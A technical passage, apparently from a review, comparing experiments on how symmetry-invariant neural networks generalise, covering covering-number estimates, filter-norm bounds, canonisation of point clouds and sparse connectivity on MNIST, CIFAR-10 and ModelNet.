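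Adly also trained a network on its average output over the correct copies and then tested it on single inputs. In the first run, it never reached the target for $n\ge3$. Training had only required the average to be right, not the output for each copy. Averaging at test time as well makes this the same model as the invariant network, and the two had identical validation curves in all 245 matched runs.

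### Covering numbers of real images

Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, estimated covering numbers from data by covering each class with balls centred on its own examples. A ball may grow until it comes close to another class, so a few large balls can cover the regions far from the boundary between classes. In the invariant version, a ball and all its transformed copies count as one.

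These covering numbers differ from those in the bounds above, which use a single radius and cover every possible input.

Dirksen and colleagues estimate the number of balls with an algorithm that builds a network to fit the training labels. The first layer is wide and random. The algorithm then picks a training image and adds a second-layer unit that responds to it and to similar images of the same class, but to no image of another class. It sets aside the images that the unit responds to and repeats the process with the rest. If the first layer is wide enough, the number of second-layer units is roughly the number of balls.

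On the standard versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ordinary and shift-invariant networks behaved similarly. The invariant network needed fewer units on MNIST but slightly more on CIFAR-10. Dirksen and colleagues suggest the networks behaved similarly because the objects in these images are already centred, which leaves few shifted copies to merge. They also suspect that invariance can make the balls smaller, since a shifted image may lie closer to another class than the original does.

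They then added every transformed copy to the data and measured how many times more units the ordinary network needed. The XOR data are four clusters of points in the plane, with opposite clusters in the same class.

| Data | Group | Order | Ordinary units ÷ invariant units |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with all copies | Half-turn | 2 | 2.07 |
| MNIST with all copies | Four horizontal shifts | 4 | 3.98 |
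| CIFAR-10 with all copies | Four horizontal shifts | 4 | 3.92 |
| XOR without added copies | Half-turn | 2 | 1.61 |

The value of 2.07 does not contradict the limit of $|G|$, which applies to covers with a fixed radius. Here the radii vary, and a randomised algorithm only estimates the number of balls. In the last row, the distribution is symmetric, but the sample does not contain exact copies of its points, so the saving is smaller.

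These ratios agree with the claim that symmetry can divide the covering number of the inputs by nearly $|G|$, but they are partly a result of the experimental design. On CIFAR-10, after the network fits about 40% of the images, each additional unit fits only about one more image. If nearly every image needs its own unit, adding three shifted copies of each makes a ratio near 4 hard to avoid.

The networks were also constructed rather than trained in the ordinary way, and the experiments measure their fit to the training data, not their accuracy on new data. The experiments therefore do not show how many examples invariance saves. A parameter count would rank the networks differently, because on the standard images the invariant network had more parameters in total. Each filter in its second layer has a separate weight for every position.

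### Filter norms and measured gaps

Behboodi and Cesa tested whether the main term of their norm bound follows the generalization gap of trained networks. They reduced MNIST and CIFAR-10 to two classes, such as small and large digits. They used a fixed random projection to turn each image into 6,400 numbers, on which a group of 32 rotations and 32 reflections acts by reordering them. They applied random members of this group to make the data symmetric, then trained one-hidden-layer networks invariant under various subgroups.

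Across groups and sample sizes, $M_1M_2/\sqrt m$ tended to be larger when the gap was larger. It also fell roughly as $1/\sqrt m$, which was not guaranteed, because the norms of trained networks can grow with the amount of data. Nagarajan and Kolter found that in deeper networks the norms grow enough to make the bounds worse as the training set gets larger.

The effect of group size is less clear. Behboodi and Cesa report that larger groups had smaller gaps and smaller norm terms, but in their summary they write that the gap seems lowest for medium-sized groups, "although the trend is unclear".

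Even a clear trend would not favour the norm bound over a parameter count. The MNIST networks all had about 2,000 hidden units, so those with larger groups had fewer filters. Each filter has 6,400 weights whatever the group, so a network has about 3.2 million weights for a group of order 4 and 200,000 for the full group of order 64. Both bounds therefore predict a smaller gap for a larger group. Every network in the comparison is equivariant, so the results also don't show whether other patterns of weight sharing would do as well, as the theory predicts for some of them.

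In another test on CIFAR-10 with 3,200 examples, restricting the filters to low frequencies reduced both the norm term and the gap. It also tended to lower test accuracy, because these networks fitted the training data less well.

### Sorting, averaging and built-in invariance

The canonisation experiments of Sverdlov and colleagues agree with bounds that cover the inputs. They also tested the methods on ModelNet10, which has ten classes of objects. Accuracy was 57.3% without sorting, 76.2% with lexicographic sorting, 78.2% with Hilbert sorting and 81.3% with Deep Sets. The four methods ranked in the same order when trained on smaller samples from ModelNet40.

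The largest distance from a test object to the nearest training object of its class matches the theory less closely than the average distance does, although it corresponds more closely to the radius of a cover. On ModelNet40, the largest distance was 0.555 with lexicographic sorting and 0.549 with Hilbert sorting, a much smaller difference than in the averages or the measured gaps.

Smaller groups produced smaller differences, as expected. In one experiment, Sverdlov and colleagues aligned each object with its principal axes. This leaves the direction of each of the three axes undecided, which gives a group of order 8. They used the same Deep Sets architecture throughout and changed only how it dealt with the directions:

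| Treatment of the directions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 72.9% |
| Fixed by a rule | 74.2% |
| Chosen at random during training | 74.2% |
| Averaged over all eight choices | 76.0% |

The largest differences came from a task in which the inputs are neural networks. Each image is stored as the weights of a small network that reproduces it, and a second network classifies the image from those weights. Reordering the hidden neurons is a parameter symmetry of the first network and therefore an input symmetry of the second. On MNIST, a plain network classified 16% of the images correctly and a canonised one 31%. DWSNet, which is built to be invariant to these reorderings, reached 87%.

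Like Deep Sets, DWSNet differs from the plain networks in more than its invariance. Part of a Deep Sets network, for example, processes only the three coordinates of one point at a time. Restricting a network to small parts of the input can improve generalisation by itself. Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, trained two networks of equal width on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels. The fully connected network fitted the noise, while the one with 3-by-3 filters largely did not.

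Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the simple geometry of small image patches. In CIFAR-10, three directions account for 90% of the variance of the 27-coordinate patches, while whole images need more than 100. They also prove a similar result without weight sharing. Part of the advantage of Deep Sets over a plain network may have the same cause. The comparison between the two ways of sorting avoids this problem because both use the same plain network and differ only in the order of the points.
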